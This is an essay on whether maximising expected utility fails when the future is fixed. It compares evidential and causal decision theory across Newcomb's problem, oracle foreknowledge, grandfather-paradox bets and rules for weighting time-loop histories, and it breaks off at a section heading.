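# Can maximising expected utility be a mistake when the future is already fixed? Time loops, prophecies and predictions

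## Expected utility and a future that cannot be changed

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. The usual rule is to take the act with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the act with the best average result when each possible result is weighted by its probability. Philosophers test this rule on strange cases. In some of the strangest, the future is already settled and the agent has learned something about it. For example, a time traveller has come back with a report, or a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of what the agent will do.

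A soldier must fight tomorrow and could spend his savings on armour tonight. A source he has every reason to trust brings him news from the future that he will survive. The rule of maximising expected utility gives no clear answer about whether he should still buy the armour, because it requires a probability of surviving without armour and he has two candidates. The probability is one if he goes by the report, which makes armour a waste of money. But it is low if he goes by what happens to men who fight without armour, and the armour he buys tonight may be the reason the report is true.

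An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam or have fun. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she has fun; failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she has fun. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. The expected utility of studying is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6, so she should study.

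She could also talk herself out of studying by reasoning that she will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with this argument and explains that it fails because it ignores how studying raises the probability of passing. The soldier who concludes from "I will survive" that armour is a waste reasons in much the same way. But his version is harder to dismiss, because he has been told which of the two outcomes will happen.

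### Two formulas and Newcomb's problem

Studying both causes passing and is a sign of it, so there is no need to decide which of the two matters. The theories disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. It scores an act A by probabilities conditional on the act:

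V(A) = the sum, over outcomes O, of P(O given A) × value of O

Here P(O given A) is P(O and A) divided by P(A), so it exists only when the agent gives A some probability above zero.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would bring about the best results in expectation, holding fixed what the act does not cause. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to the philosopher David Lewis, the formula is:

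U(A) = the sum, over hypotheses K, of P(K) × value of doing A if K is true

Each K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does. P(K) is not conditional on the act A, because the act has no influence over which K is true. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, builds the same quantity from three ingredients: the agent's credences (its degrees of belief), its desires, and a function that takes a possible world and an act and returns the probabilities of the worlds that would result if the agent did that act there. Causal theorists define this function in different ways, which makes no difference in everyday cases but starts to matter when the agent receives information from the future.

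The standard case for separating the two theories is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. If the forecast was that she would take only the opaque box, the predictor put $1,000,000 in it; otherwise the predictor left it empty. She knows all this, and also that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose.

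| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

By the evidential formula, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

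For the causal formula, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Her choice cannot change whether it is there, so p is the same in both sums. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000, whatever p is.

The textbook chapter adds an argument for the causal side that needs no formula. Suppose the agent has a friend who can see into the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or holds the million. The agent knows in advance what the advice would be, so it is odd for her to take only the opaque box merely because she has no such friend.

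### Good news and riches

Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of a 1981 paper, accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters outside the agent's control. One-boxing gives the agent excellent news about what the predictor did yesterday but has no effect on it.

Gallow makes the complaint with a simpler case. There are two boxes, Lefty and Righty, and the agent may take one. If the predictor foresaw that she would take Lefty, both boxes contain $100; if the predictor foresaw Righty, both contain $10. The agent is certain that the prediction was correct. The news that she will take Lefty is worth $100 to her, and the news that she will take Righty is worth $10, so under EDT she should be willing to pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. She would then be paying for a box with the same contents as the free one. Gallow grants that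 most people feel drawn to Lefty. He thinks this is because the agent controls what she has reason to believe about the boxes and mistakes this for control over the boxes, though he grants that a committed evidentialist need not accept this explanation.

EDT can even recommend paying to avoid information. In an exercise in the same textbook, Newcomb's predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays £100,000, and under EDT she should pay. The reasoning is probably that if she saw the contents, she would take both boxes whatever they were, and a good predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Refusing to pay is therefore strong evidence that the box is empty.

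One-boxers have a good retort: if two-boxers are so clever, why ain't they rich? Almost everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000, and almost everyone who takes both gets $1,000. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, since "riches were reserved for the irrational". The textbook compares this to air travel, where business-class passengers are richer than those in economy, but flying business class would not make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxer was lucky to have a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and she took the smaller sum.

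Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) point out in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* that the two-boxer can return the taunt by asking the one-boxer why she isn't *richer*, given the $1,000 she didn't take. They think each side judges the other by a standard that the other rejects.

Lewis came close to the same conclusion by a more careful route. He asked whether everyone, evidentialists included, must admit that a predictor could arrange for irrational people to end up rich. To find out, he tried to construct a reversed version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor leaves the million only for people who will choose irrationally *by EDT's standard*. If one-boxing is irrational by that standard, the predictor rewards it, so a one-boxer can expect the million and EDT ranks one-boxing first after all. The same thing happens if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If the two acts tie, the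 predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is ahead by the visible $1,000 and there is no tie. Every version of the case is therefore inconsistent. An evidentialist can never expect to lose out in the way that a two-boxer knowingly does in Newcomb's problem, so she may consistently go on counting the two-boxer's poverty against him, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

One attempt to get past it is Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021), which proposes that rational choice tends, in the long run, to lead to creating wealth rather than possessing it. This keeps some link between rationality and wealth, but an evidentialist who judges choices by how much money people end up with has no obvious reason to accept creation in place of possession. The retort alone seems unlikely to settle what an agent should do in a time loop or after a prophecy.

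### A fixed timeline

In Newcomb's problem, the settled fact is in the past. Bourne and Caddick Bourne observe that it need not be, since the prediction could come after the choice, provided that what ends up in the box does not causally depend on what the agent does. But putting the settled fact in the future raises a worry that the ordinary problem does not, about whether a choice can make any difference if the future is fixed.

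A fixed timeline has a single history, and a time traveller can take part in the past but cannot change it. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) argued that the "original" 1921 and the "new" 1921 that the traveller visits are the same year, so whatever he does there, he did all along. Many films work differently. In some, the traveller arrives on a second branch of time, where events unfold differently while the first branch carries on without him. Lewis thought such a story was consistent but denied that it was about changing the past, since the events on the first branch stay as they were. In other films, the traveller overwrites history, so that what happened at a given date is first one thing and later another. That seems to require a second dimension of time in which the rewriting takes place.

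If the timeline is fixed, a true report from the future that a city will burn means that the city will burn. If time branches, the report may describe only the branch that the traveller left, and if history can be rewritten, it may describe a version of events that no longer holds. For this reason, Gallow sets both possibilities aside and assumes that facts about the future are as determinate and unchanging as facts about the past.

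Changing the past is also different from affecting it. One worry about time travel is that a traveller might do something to his younger self that he remembers never happened to him. *On Lewis's Way Out* (Smith, 2026) traces this worry back at least to the logician Kurt Gödel. Such an act would be a contradiction, and on a fixed timeline it does not occur. But nothing stops a traveller from pinching his younger self on the arm if somebody did pinch him there that day. The traveller then causes the pinch, and his act makes a difference within a history that is consistent all the way round the loop.

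Lewis next noticed that the future, like the past, cannot be changed, if changing it means making it first one way and then another. But people constantly make the future different from how it would have been without them. If a woman waters her plants in July and they are alive in August, when they would otherwise have been dead, she has made a difference to August without changing it in that sense. This is true however settled the future is.

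The fatalist wrongly infers "it will happen whatever I do" from "it will happen". Lewis's example was his own vote. He was not going to vote Republican that autumn, so it was already true in 1548 that he would not, and the fatalist infers that he could not. Lewis replied that this is a fact about the future stated as if it were about the past, and that it has no bearing on what he was able to do. He made a similar point about knowledge. When somebody knows tonight what will happen tomorrow, his having the belief is a fact about tonight, but its being correct is a fact about tomorrow. So the soldier's knowledge that he will survive does not act as an extra force keeping him alive. If he survives because of the armour, the armour is part of what makes his belief true.

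### Foreknowledge

Gallow uses *foreknowledge* to mean knowledge that is at least partly about the future, where the future events themselves cause the belief. Most knowledge about the future doesn't qualify. Gallow knows that it will snow in Toronto next winter, for example, but he knows it from past winters. In an earlier draft of the paper, Gallow (2021) extends the term to information that falls short of knowledge, on the ground that rational choice depends on what an agent has reason to believe. The wider sense is more useful here. An *oracle* is any source of foreknowledge, whether a time traveller, a crystal ball or a dream. The cases are instructive even for someone who doubts that oracles exist, because an agent could have good reason to take the possibility seriously.

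Newcomb's predictor is not an oracle in this sense, because it infers what the agent will do from studying her as she was the day before. Causation runs forward as usual, whereas with an oracle the later event causes the earlier report. An oracle also tells the agent something, while the predictor keeps its forecast hidden from her.

One of Gallow's examples shows how alike the two kinds of case can still look. On Christmas Eve, an agent has a decorative sticker to put on one of two wrapped gifts, one for her and one for her sister. One gift contains the toy the agent wants and the other contains a lump of coal. The oracle announces that the gift she puts the sticker on contains the toy. Under EDT, she should put it on her own gift, because that guarantees the good news that she is getting the toy. Under CDT, as Gallow applies it, it does not matter where she puts the sticker, because the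 gifts are already wrapped and the sticker cannot change what is in them.

Many people find the second answer hard to accept, and some philosophers otherwise sympathetic to causal reasoning think that foreknowledge calls for special treatment. Christopher Hitchcock proposes a rule that matches CDT until an oracle speaks. The agent first works out what each act would bring about on her ordinary evidence, and only then takes the foreknowledge into account. If the toy is worth 100 to her and coal 0, this rule gives 100 for putting the sticker on her own gift and 0 for putting it on her sister's. Huw Price, as Bourne and Caddick Bourne report, goes further and thinks such cases show that CDT has the wrong conception of rational choice altogether. Gallow answers that anyone who has resisted the lure of Lefty should resist the sticker too. This is consistent, but it will only persuade readers who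 did resist Lefty.

### What the mistake might be

Someone who thinks maximising expected utility is a mistake when the future is settled could have at least four different complaints, and each needs a different fix.

The agent may be using the wrong probabilities. An event's objective chance is its probability given the state of the world, whatever anyone believes, and this can differ from the credence of someone who has heard from an oracle. A fair coin may have a 50% chance of heads, but a person with a trustworthy report of tails should be nearly sure of tails. If she multiplies the prizes by 50% anyway, she will bet badly. The mistake is in her probabilities, so she can correct them and still maximise expected utility.

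An agent can also have sensible credences but be wrong about what an act would bring about. Suppose the agent with the sticker has put it on her own gift, which contains the toy, and wonders what would have happened if she had put it on her sister's. If she holds the oracle's announcement fixed, she concludes that her sister's gift would have contained the toy, and so that Santa would have packed the gifts differently. If she holds the packing fixed, she concludes that the announcement would have been false or that the oracle would have made a different one. The expected utility formula takes the answer as an input, so it cannot settle which way of reasoning is right. Gallow thinks the second is right for choice, and he blames several of the supposed counterexamples to CDT on bad theories of this kind of "what if".

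A third complaint is that the formulas above compare single acts, given everything the agent knows at the time. She might do better to compare policies, which assign an act to each thing she might observe, and to carry out the best one even when an act it requires looks bad by the time she reaches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a modest version of this idea for Newcomb's problem. On this version, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the predictor will respond to the disposition, but taking one box is still irrational when the moment comes. Updateless decision theory drops the claim that following through is irrational and has the agent act on the policy. Its relatives, timeless and functional decision theory, also have her choose as if settling more than a single act. All three still have her maximise an expectation, but over different things.

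Finally, the sum may have no value, or no stable one. A probability conditional on an act is undefined once the agent is certain that she will not do it. Lewis was not troubled by this, because an agent who is still deliberating is not yet certain what she will do. That reply is somewhat less convincing if an oracle has announced her choice in advance. CDT has a different difficulty. Its advice can be prediction-sensitive, meaning that it can change with how likely the agent thinks she is to take each act. Leaning towards an option can then be enough to make it look worse, or better. Gallow accepts that this is a problem for CDT but denies that foreknowledge is the cause, since a predictor with no access to the future can also produce it.

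## Betting on a time traveller who tries to kill his grandfather

In Lewis's 1976 paper, a man named Tim travels back to 1921 to shoot his grandfather, who has no children yet. Tim has a gun and plenty of target practice. On a fixed timeline he fails anyway, because Grandfather lived to have children and 1921 happens only once. Lewis thought Tim would fail for "some commonplace reason". A noise might distract him, or he might miss or lose his nerve.

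Lewis held that Tim can kill Grandfather in one sense, given his gun and his aim, but can't in another, given that Grandfather survived 1921. Mulder and Dieks (2017) agree in *Is Time Travel Too Strange to Be Possible?*, and add that at any given moment people do only one of the many things they are able to do. According to Richmond's *Time Travel* (2022), however, Kadri Vihvelin denies that Tim is able to kill Grandfather in any ordinary sense, because he doesn't succeed in any world like ours. Richard Hanley replies with cases in which the traveller kills his target and a suitable replacement takes the target's place in history. A bet on Tim doesn't require settling this dispute, because it depends on whether he kills Grandfather, not on whether he is able to.

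### Ten million to one

The philosopher Nikk Effingham turned the story into a bet in his book *Time Travel: Probability and Impossibility* (2020). A healthy and determined man plans to go back to 1930 and kill Pappy, his grandfather. A bookmaker offers odds of ten million to one on his success. The bettor is certain of all the relevant facts, including that Pappy is the man's grandfather and that nobody will rise from the dead.

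Suppose that armed, determined killers succeed 98% of the time in ordinary life. At that rate, a $1 bet has an expected value of 0.98 × $10,000,000 − 0.02 × $1, or about $9.8 million, but it is certain to lose. Bourne and Caddick Bourne report that Effingham thinks it would be mad to take the bet but sensible to take the same odds on the man killing Pappy tomorrow, with no time travel involved.

The mistake here is using the wrong probabilities. In *Time Travel*, a review of Effingham's book, Miller (2021) explains that Effingham separates chance from credence. The objective chance of killing Pappy is the same as the chance of a similar killing in similar circumstances without time travel, so it is well above zero. But the bettor knows the killing won't happen, so her credence in it should be zero. The bet is then worth −$1, and she should refuse it.

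At these odds, the bet is foolish only for somebody who is certain that Pappy is the man's grandfather and that the timeline is fixed. If she thought there was even one chance in a million that Pappy was not his grandfather, and that the killing would then succeed 98% of the time, the bet would have an expected value of nearly $9. Most people would have larger doubts than that about the family tree or the timeline.

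A small model with illustrative numbers helps show where the zero comes from. Before accounting for the time loop, the bettor gives an attempt on the grandfather a probability of 0.5 and any attempt a 2% chance of failing. The bettor then discards every history that contradicts itself and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one, which is called *conditioning on consistency*.

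| History | Probability by ordinary chances | Consistent? | Probability after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 0.50 | Yes | about 0.98 |
| Attempt fails | 0.01 | Yes | about 0.02 |
| Attempt succeeds | 0.49 | No | 0 |

The probabilities of the consistent histories add up to 0.51, of which failed attempts account for 0.01. The probability of an attempt therefore falls from 50% to 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 2%, and any attempt is certain to fail. So a bettor who has only heard about the plan should expect that the man probably won't get as far as raising the gun. If she sees him raise it, she should expect a misfire, a miss or some other mishap, and she can still rank these by how often they happen in ordinary life.

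The same reasoning gives a strange result when the man plans to keep trying. Suppose he will make five attempts unless a heart attack, with a chance of one in a million, kills him first. The chance of five separate failures is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about one in 312 million. If these are the only ways for the grandfather to survive, the heart attack is about 300 times more likely than the five mishaps. With a single attempt, an ordinary mishap would have been 20,000 times more likely than the heart attack. Miller reports that Effingham applies this reasoning to time machines in general. If everyone had one, a single disaster such as a nuclear war would be more likely to keep travellers out of the past than a long run of separate breakdowns. Effingham concludes that people should avoid time travel even if they learn how to do it.

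### A trick that depends on a virus

That advice assumes that deciding against time travel would help to prevent the disaster. Effingham argues for this using a case called PLAGUE. An agent can give up 20 units of value to trick Enemy into trying to use a time machine. Enemy's death would be worth 1,000, his using the machine successfully would be worth −10,000, and his simply living would be worth 0. The agent is certain that, once tricked, Enemy will activate the machine unless a random event next week releases a virus that kills him first. The chance of that event is tiny, and she cannot affect it. But she also accepts Effingham's argument that her credence in Enemy's success should be effectively zero.

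| | Virus kills Enemy | No virus |
|---|---|---|
| Trick Enemy | 1,000 − 20 = 980 | −10,000 − 20 = −10,020 |
| Leave him alone | 1,000 | 0 |

Going by the ordinary chances, there will almost certainly be no virus, so the trick is worth about −10,020 and leaving Enemy alone about 0. On Effingham's reading, the trick is worth 980, because there will be a virus if Enemy tries to use the machine.

EDT gives the same verdict as Effingham, since the probability of the virus given the trick is close to one. CDT seems to give a different one. A causal theorist who thinks that the trick has no influence on the virus can consider each column of the table separately, as in Newcomb's problem. The trick wastes 20 if the virus is coming and leads to catastrophe if it isn't, so she should leave Enemy alone. This reasoning is awkward because it relies on a catastrophe that she is certain will not happen.

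Effingham argues that the causal theorist has misjudged what depends on what. He uses a common test for claims of the form "if I did this, that would happen", which is to look at what happens in the possible worlds most like the actual one where the agent does the thing. If the bettor holds fixed the time traveller's aim and the state of his gun, he would kill his grandfather, Pappy, if he tried, but if she holds fixed that Pappy lived, he would fail. She avoids losing her money only if she relies on the second claim, so Effingham takes it to be the one that matters for choice. He concludes that impossible worlds are always less like the actual world than possible ones are, however remarkable the coincidences in the possible ones.

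Effingham holds that in PLAGUE most journeys to the past are impossible in the strictest sense, though physics gives them some chance of happening. The few possible kinds would take remarkable luck. So in the nearest world where the agent tricks Enemy, the virus kills him, and in the nearest world where she doesn't, there is no virus. The virus depends on the trick in this sense, even though nothing physical passes from one to the other. Effingham says this dependence either is causation or should stand in for it in exotic time-travel cases. CDT would then recommend the trick as well.

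Bourne and Caddick Bourne object that this argument shows at most that impossibility makes a difference to a causal theorist, and that time travel itself is irrelevant to it. PLAGUE supports their objection, since nobody in it travels in time. They also deny that the result extends to Effingham's other cases, such as WAR, where a traveller brings news of a nuclear war, and THUMBS, where a future newspaper mentions a missing thumb. The objection does not affect the grandfather bet, because there the bettor only has to predict a failure. In PLAGUE, the agent has to believe that she can produce an event whose chance she cannot affect, and a causal theorist could reasonably deny that this counts as producing it.

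### Are the failures too much of a coincidence?

If time travel were common, many attempts like Tim's would fail, each for an unrelated reason. Paul Horwich argued in *Asymmetries in Time* (1987) that this would be a very striking coincidence, and that time travel into the local past is therefore improbable. Huw Price endorsed the argument in a 1996 book.

Ismael (2003), in *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument*, examined the argument using a device described by John Earman, which avoids questions about human motives. A rocket can fire a probe into the past. If a sensor detects the returning probe, a safety switch stops the rocket from firing it. If everything works, the probe is fired if and only if it isn't, so something always goes wrong. In Ismael's version, technicians start 70 such rockets once a minute, 16 hours a day, for 17 years, and every attempt ends in some malfunction.

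Ismael denies that these failures are a coincidence. She compares them to the times she has failed to reach her mother by telephone. Each failure has its own explanation, but it is no surprise that they are all failures, because she picked them for that reason. A successful self-defeating launch is a contradiction, so any list of attempts will contain only failures.

She then makes the case harder for herself by adding a button that disconnects the safety switch. The rockets work almost every time when the button is down and never when it is up, although the faults that stop them have nothing to do with the button. This looks like a coincidence, since "the button is up" does not mean "the launch fails". She answers that a raised button closes the loop, and in a closed loop a launch can happen only if some later fault breaks the chain. A launch is then a sign of a coming fault, just as any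 event is a sign of the conditions it needed. She thinks the only oddity is that some of those conditions lie in the launch's future.

Nicholas Smith had made a related reply to Horwich in 1997, arguing that the absence of such patterns so far is no argument against somebody with a specific reason to expect them. A person can reassure an anxious friend that the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has, but this would not refute an astronomer who claims to have found a reason why the Earth will stop turning tonight.

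Price (2026), in *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel*, now accepts that Smith and Ismael were right and that his earlier argument begged the question. But he doesn't think this makes time travel plausible. He compares it with Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo pointed out that, on this view, a light stone and a heavy one tied together should fall both slower and faster than the heavy stone alone. A stubborn Aristotelian could reply that some accident will always spoil the experiment. This reply is consistent, and calling the accidents improbable would beg the question against him, but it is still a poor reason to believe Aristotle. Price thinks people can likewise reject time travel because its drawbacks as a theory outweigh its benefits. It would allow faster-than-light signals, which many physicists want to exclude, and he knows of no strong argument that it is part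 of the actual world.

Price gives the bettor a reason to doubt that a man who claims to be a time traveller is one, but no reason to expect a real time traveller to succeed in killing his grandfather. But the dispute makes the earlier calculations less secure. The 2% failure rate and the one-in-a-million chance of a heart attack came from a world without time loops, and if Smith is right, ordinary experience may be a poor guide to how often things go wrong in a world that has them.

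### Loops with no consistent history, and loops with several

Lewis could always find a consistent ending for Tim because guns and nerves can fail. If nothing in the loop can fail, there may be no consistent history. The simplest example is a computer that receives a 0 or a 1 from the future and sends the other one back in time. No history is consistent here because the number the computer receives would have to be the same as the number it sends.

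Physicists have looked for this problem in *closed timelike curves*, which are paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past. Some solutions of Einstein's equations of general relativity contain them, though nobody knows whether they can exist in our universe. In a standard test case, a billiard ball heads for a tunnel that will take it into the past, where it is on course to knock its younger self away from the entrance. In *Reversible time travel with freedom of choice*, Baumeler, Costa and colleagues (2017) recount that physicists found a consistent solution in every case they studied. The older ball comes out at a slightly different angle and nudges its younger self just enough to produce that angle.

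Other loops have too many consistent histories. Mulder and Dieks describe a spacetime with a small region that contains closed curves and that nothing from outside needs to enter. A full description of the world before the region does not determine how many particles circle inside it, so infinitely many histories fit the same past, even if the physical laws are deterministic.

An agent facing several consistent histories has no expected utility to maximise until she knows how to weight them. Suppose she receives a one-word message from tomorrow, either "heads" or "tails", and tomorrow she will send back an exact copy. Either word gives a consistent history. Before she reads it, somebody offers her a $40 ticket that pays $100 if the word is "heads". If the two histories have equal weight, the ticket is worth $50 and she should buy it, but if "heads" has a weight of 10%, it is worth $10 and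 she shouldn't. Consistency doesn't determine the weights, and her ordinary experience doesn't seem to either.

### Rules for weighting histories

*Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, by Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, describes a rule that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1991. The rule requires only that the probabilities be the same after a trip round the loop, not that a single definite history be consistent with itself.

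Suppose a traveller always kills her grandfather if she is born, and let p be the probability that she is born. If she is born, the killing prevents her birth, and if she is not, nobody interferes and she is born. One trip round the loop therefore turns p into 1 − p. The two must be equal, so p = 1/2, and she kills her grandfather with probability 1/2. A loop with finitely many states always has at least one solution of this kind, but it can have more. For the copied message, every split between "heads" and "tails" is a solution, so the rule does not determine what the ticket is worth.

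The rule also gives an odd answer about Effingham's bet, which cannot win on a fixed timeline. If the traveller's gun fails 2% of the time, she is born either when she does not exist to kill her grandfather, or when she exists and fails. The probability that she is born, p, is therefore (1 − p) + 0.02p. This makes p about 0.505, and the probability that she kills him about 0.495. Taken at face value, that makes a $1 bet on the killing at ten million to one worth almost $5 million. Mulder and Dieks explain that Deutsch was describing a case where the traveller arrives in another of the many worlds that some physicists find in quantum mechanics. They object that this does not address the original puzzle, in which a man returns to his own past in his own world.

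The main rival to Deutsch's answer is conditioning on consistency, as in the table above. Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed a quantum version in 2011. Suppose we give equal weight, at the start of the loop, to the traveller being born and not being born. If she is not born, nobody stops her birth, which is a contradiction. If she is born and her gun works, she prevents her own birth, which is also a contradiction. Only the history in which she is born and fails is left, so it gets a probability of one. This fits the fixed timeline much better than Deutsch's answer does.

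Aaronson and colleagues point out two drawbacks of conditioning. If the gun never fails, no history is left to condition on and the probabilities are undefined, so Lloyd's group has to require that at least one history always remains. The answer can also depend on the starting weights. With the copied message, conditioning returns whatever weights the agent began with, so she still needs a reason to choose them.

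Lee (2011), in *A Finite State Model for Time Travel*, uses a stricter rule. He multiplies the probabilities of all the steps in a history, including the step that depends on the future, and requires the totals for all histories to sum to one without rescaling. In the illustration with the table, they sum to 0.51, so under his rule the situation cannot arise. In his version of the grandfather case, an agent sends a signal back to kill himself, and the signal never fails. Lee shows that the agent is then certain to be dead before he could send it. If the signal sometimes fails, the only other possibility is that it makes no difference to the agent's chance of survival. Lee's rule keeps the familiar laws of probability by excluding many loops that the other two rules allow.

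Expected utility also relies on averaging over what the agent doesn't know. Aaronson and colleagues report an objection by Charles Bennett and colleagues (2009) that this can fail in Deutsch's model, because feeding a random mixture of inputs into a loop need not give the same result as running the loop on each input and averaging. Aaronson's group accepts this and thinks almost any model of time loops will have the same feature. An agent who is unsure about the state of such a loop may therefore have to treat her uncertainty as part of the set-up.

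Bourne and Caddick Bourne describe a version of Newcomb's problem, called FLUKOMB, in which the rule for weighting histories matters. The machine that fills the opaque box receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the agent takes, so it doesn't need to predict anything. If she decides to take only the opaque box, it will contain $1,000,000. If she decides to take both, there are two consistent histories. In one, the record shows two boxes and she leaves with $1,000. In the other, the record shows one box because an accident stops her from grabbing the second, and she leaves with $1,000,000.

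Suppose such accidents happen 2% of the time. Under Deutsch's rule, deciding to take both boxes is worth 0.98 × $1,000 + 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,980. Conditioning on consistency gives the same figure if the two possible records start with equal weight. If the one-box record starts with a weight of 90%, the figure rises to about $156,000. Deciding to take one box is worth about $1,000,000 in each case.

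Even so, Bourne and Caddick Bourne think a causal theorist could choose both boxes. If the million is there, she would at least have tried for the extra $1,000, and if it isn't, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. They grant that CDT does not require this, since she could focus instead on how successfully taking both boxes causes the opaque one to be empty. The second argument seems more natural for a causal theorist. She differed from the evidential theorist in Newcomb's problem because her choice had no effect on the contents of the box, and here it does.

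### Answers and plays from nowhere

A time loop that has to be consistent can apparently be used to solve problems. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a circuit that takes an approximate answer to a problem and produces a better one. In Moravec (1998), *"Fixed point" finder*, the circuit's output goes back in time to become its input. Only an answer that the circuit cannot improve can go round the loop unchanged, so a perfect solution appears at once, provided that "the whole circuit doesn't break".

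Aaronson and colleagues give a precise version. The task is to find a string of zeros and ones that meets a long list of conditions, a standard example of a problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A computer receives a string from the future. If the string meets the conditions, the computer sends it back unchanged. If not, the computer treats the string as a number, adds one, and sends back the result. After the last possible string, it returns to the first. When solutions exist, Deutsch's rule puts all the probability on them, because every other string is replaced by the next one. When there are none, every string is equally likely. The computer therefore gets the answer by checking only one string.

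Which problems a computer could solve with such a loop depends on the rule. With Deutsch's rule and loops of limited size, it could efficiently solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the ordinary one would take. With conditioning on consistency, it could efficiently solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe is smaller. If the loop's size is unlimited, Deutsch's rule allows a computer to find out in finite time whether any program will ever stop running, which Alan Turing proved no ordinary computer can do in general. But unlimited loops don't always have a solution. If a computer receives a whole number and sends back the next one, no set of probabilities stays the same, because the smallest number that had any probability before the trip has none after it.

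Moravec's proviso about the circuit breaking is serious, because the loop is also consistent if the computer never turns on. Aaronson and colleagues note that critics have questioned the power of these machines for that reason. Suppose a problem has one solution among all the strings of 60 binary digits, each equally likely at the start. The chance of starting with the right string is about one in a billion billion. If the computer has one chance in a billion of failing to start, then, given that the loop must be consistent, that failure is about a billion times more likely than the right answer. Somebody who bought the machine expecting a solution would have made the same mistake as the bettor who used ordinary success rates for the grandfather, because both ignored how the loop changes the odds.

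Deutsch was more troubled by a loop that contains no contradiction. A traveller from the 21st century goes to Elizabethan England and dictates Shakespeare's plays to him. Shakespeare writes them down, and they survive for the traveller to read and take back, so nobody composed them. Lewis had no objection in principle to loops of this kind, as Richmond explains. But consistency alone doesn't determine which plays are in the loop, since the traveller could have dictated any other text that survived the centuries unchanged. As with the copied message, a bet on which play comes out of the loop has no expected value until somebody assigns probabilities to the possible plays.

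Lee's rule excludes a similar case, in which a mathematical proof comes only from the future and never gets lost. His model allows such a loop if people can lose the proof and rediscover it, but only when having it early does not change the probability of having it later.

### Loops that leave everyone free to choose

All of these rules must cover loops in which some combinations of actions produce a contradiction. Baumeler and colleagues asked whether loops could exist in which no combination does. They imagined people in separate regions of spacetime, each of whom receives something from the past, does anything they like with it and sends something into the future. Loops may connect the regions but may not lie inside any of them. They proved that if every possible combination of actions has at least one consistent history, each has exactly one. The agent then needs no rule for weighting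 histories, because everyone's actions together determine which one occurs.

With one region, this requirement rules out any message to oneself. With two, messages can travel in only one direction, as in ordinary life, but with three, real time travel becomes possible. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each receive a 0 or a 1 and then send out a positive or negative number. Alice receives a 1 only if Bob's number is negative and Carol's is positive. Bob receives a 1 only if Carol's is negative and Alice's is positive, and Carol receives a 1 only if Alice's is negative and Bob's is positive. Carol's number determines whether Alice can send a message to Bob or Bob can send one to Alice, and the same holds for the other pairs, so each person is in both the past and the future of the others.

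They cannot produce a contradiction with this arrangement, whatever they try. If all three send a negative number after a 1 and a positive number after a 0, the only consistent history is that they all receive a 0 and send a positive number. If they all do the reverse, they all receive a 0 and send a negative number. Tobar and Costa (2020), in *Reversible dynamics with closed time-like curves and freedom of choice*, extended the result to any number of regions and found that four regions allow kinds of loop that cannot be reduced to the three-region case.

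An agent in one of these loops can calculate expected utility in the usual way. She needs probabilities for what the other people will do, but what she receives before acting never depends on what she does next. Baumeler and colleagues also found that the quantum rule based on conditioning agrees with their model wherever their model applies. But Tim's trip depends on his having been born, and his birth depends on what he does in 1921, so his loop breaks the framework's requirement. The framework excludes trips like his, so nobody using it needs to predict what will go wrong with his gun.

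## A coin whose result is already known

An agent can go wrong by relying on ordinary chances even when there is no time loop and nothing she does affects the event. In a case Gallow calls FOREKNOWN LOSS, somebody is about to toss a fair coin and offers the agent a ticket that costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads. Before she decides, an oracle brings news from the future that the coin will land tails. She has every reason to trust the oracle, so she knows the ticket would lose her $50.

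On one standard way of applying CDT, she should buy the ticket, even though it seems obvious that she shouldn't. After subtracting the price, she would gain $100 on heads and lose $50 on tails. Weighted by the coin's objective chances, buying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, while refusing is worth nothing. The oracle's news doesn't affect this sum, because it changes what she believes and the sum uses only the chances.

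### The Principal Principle and its exception

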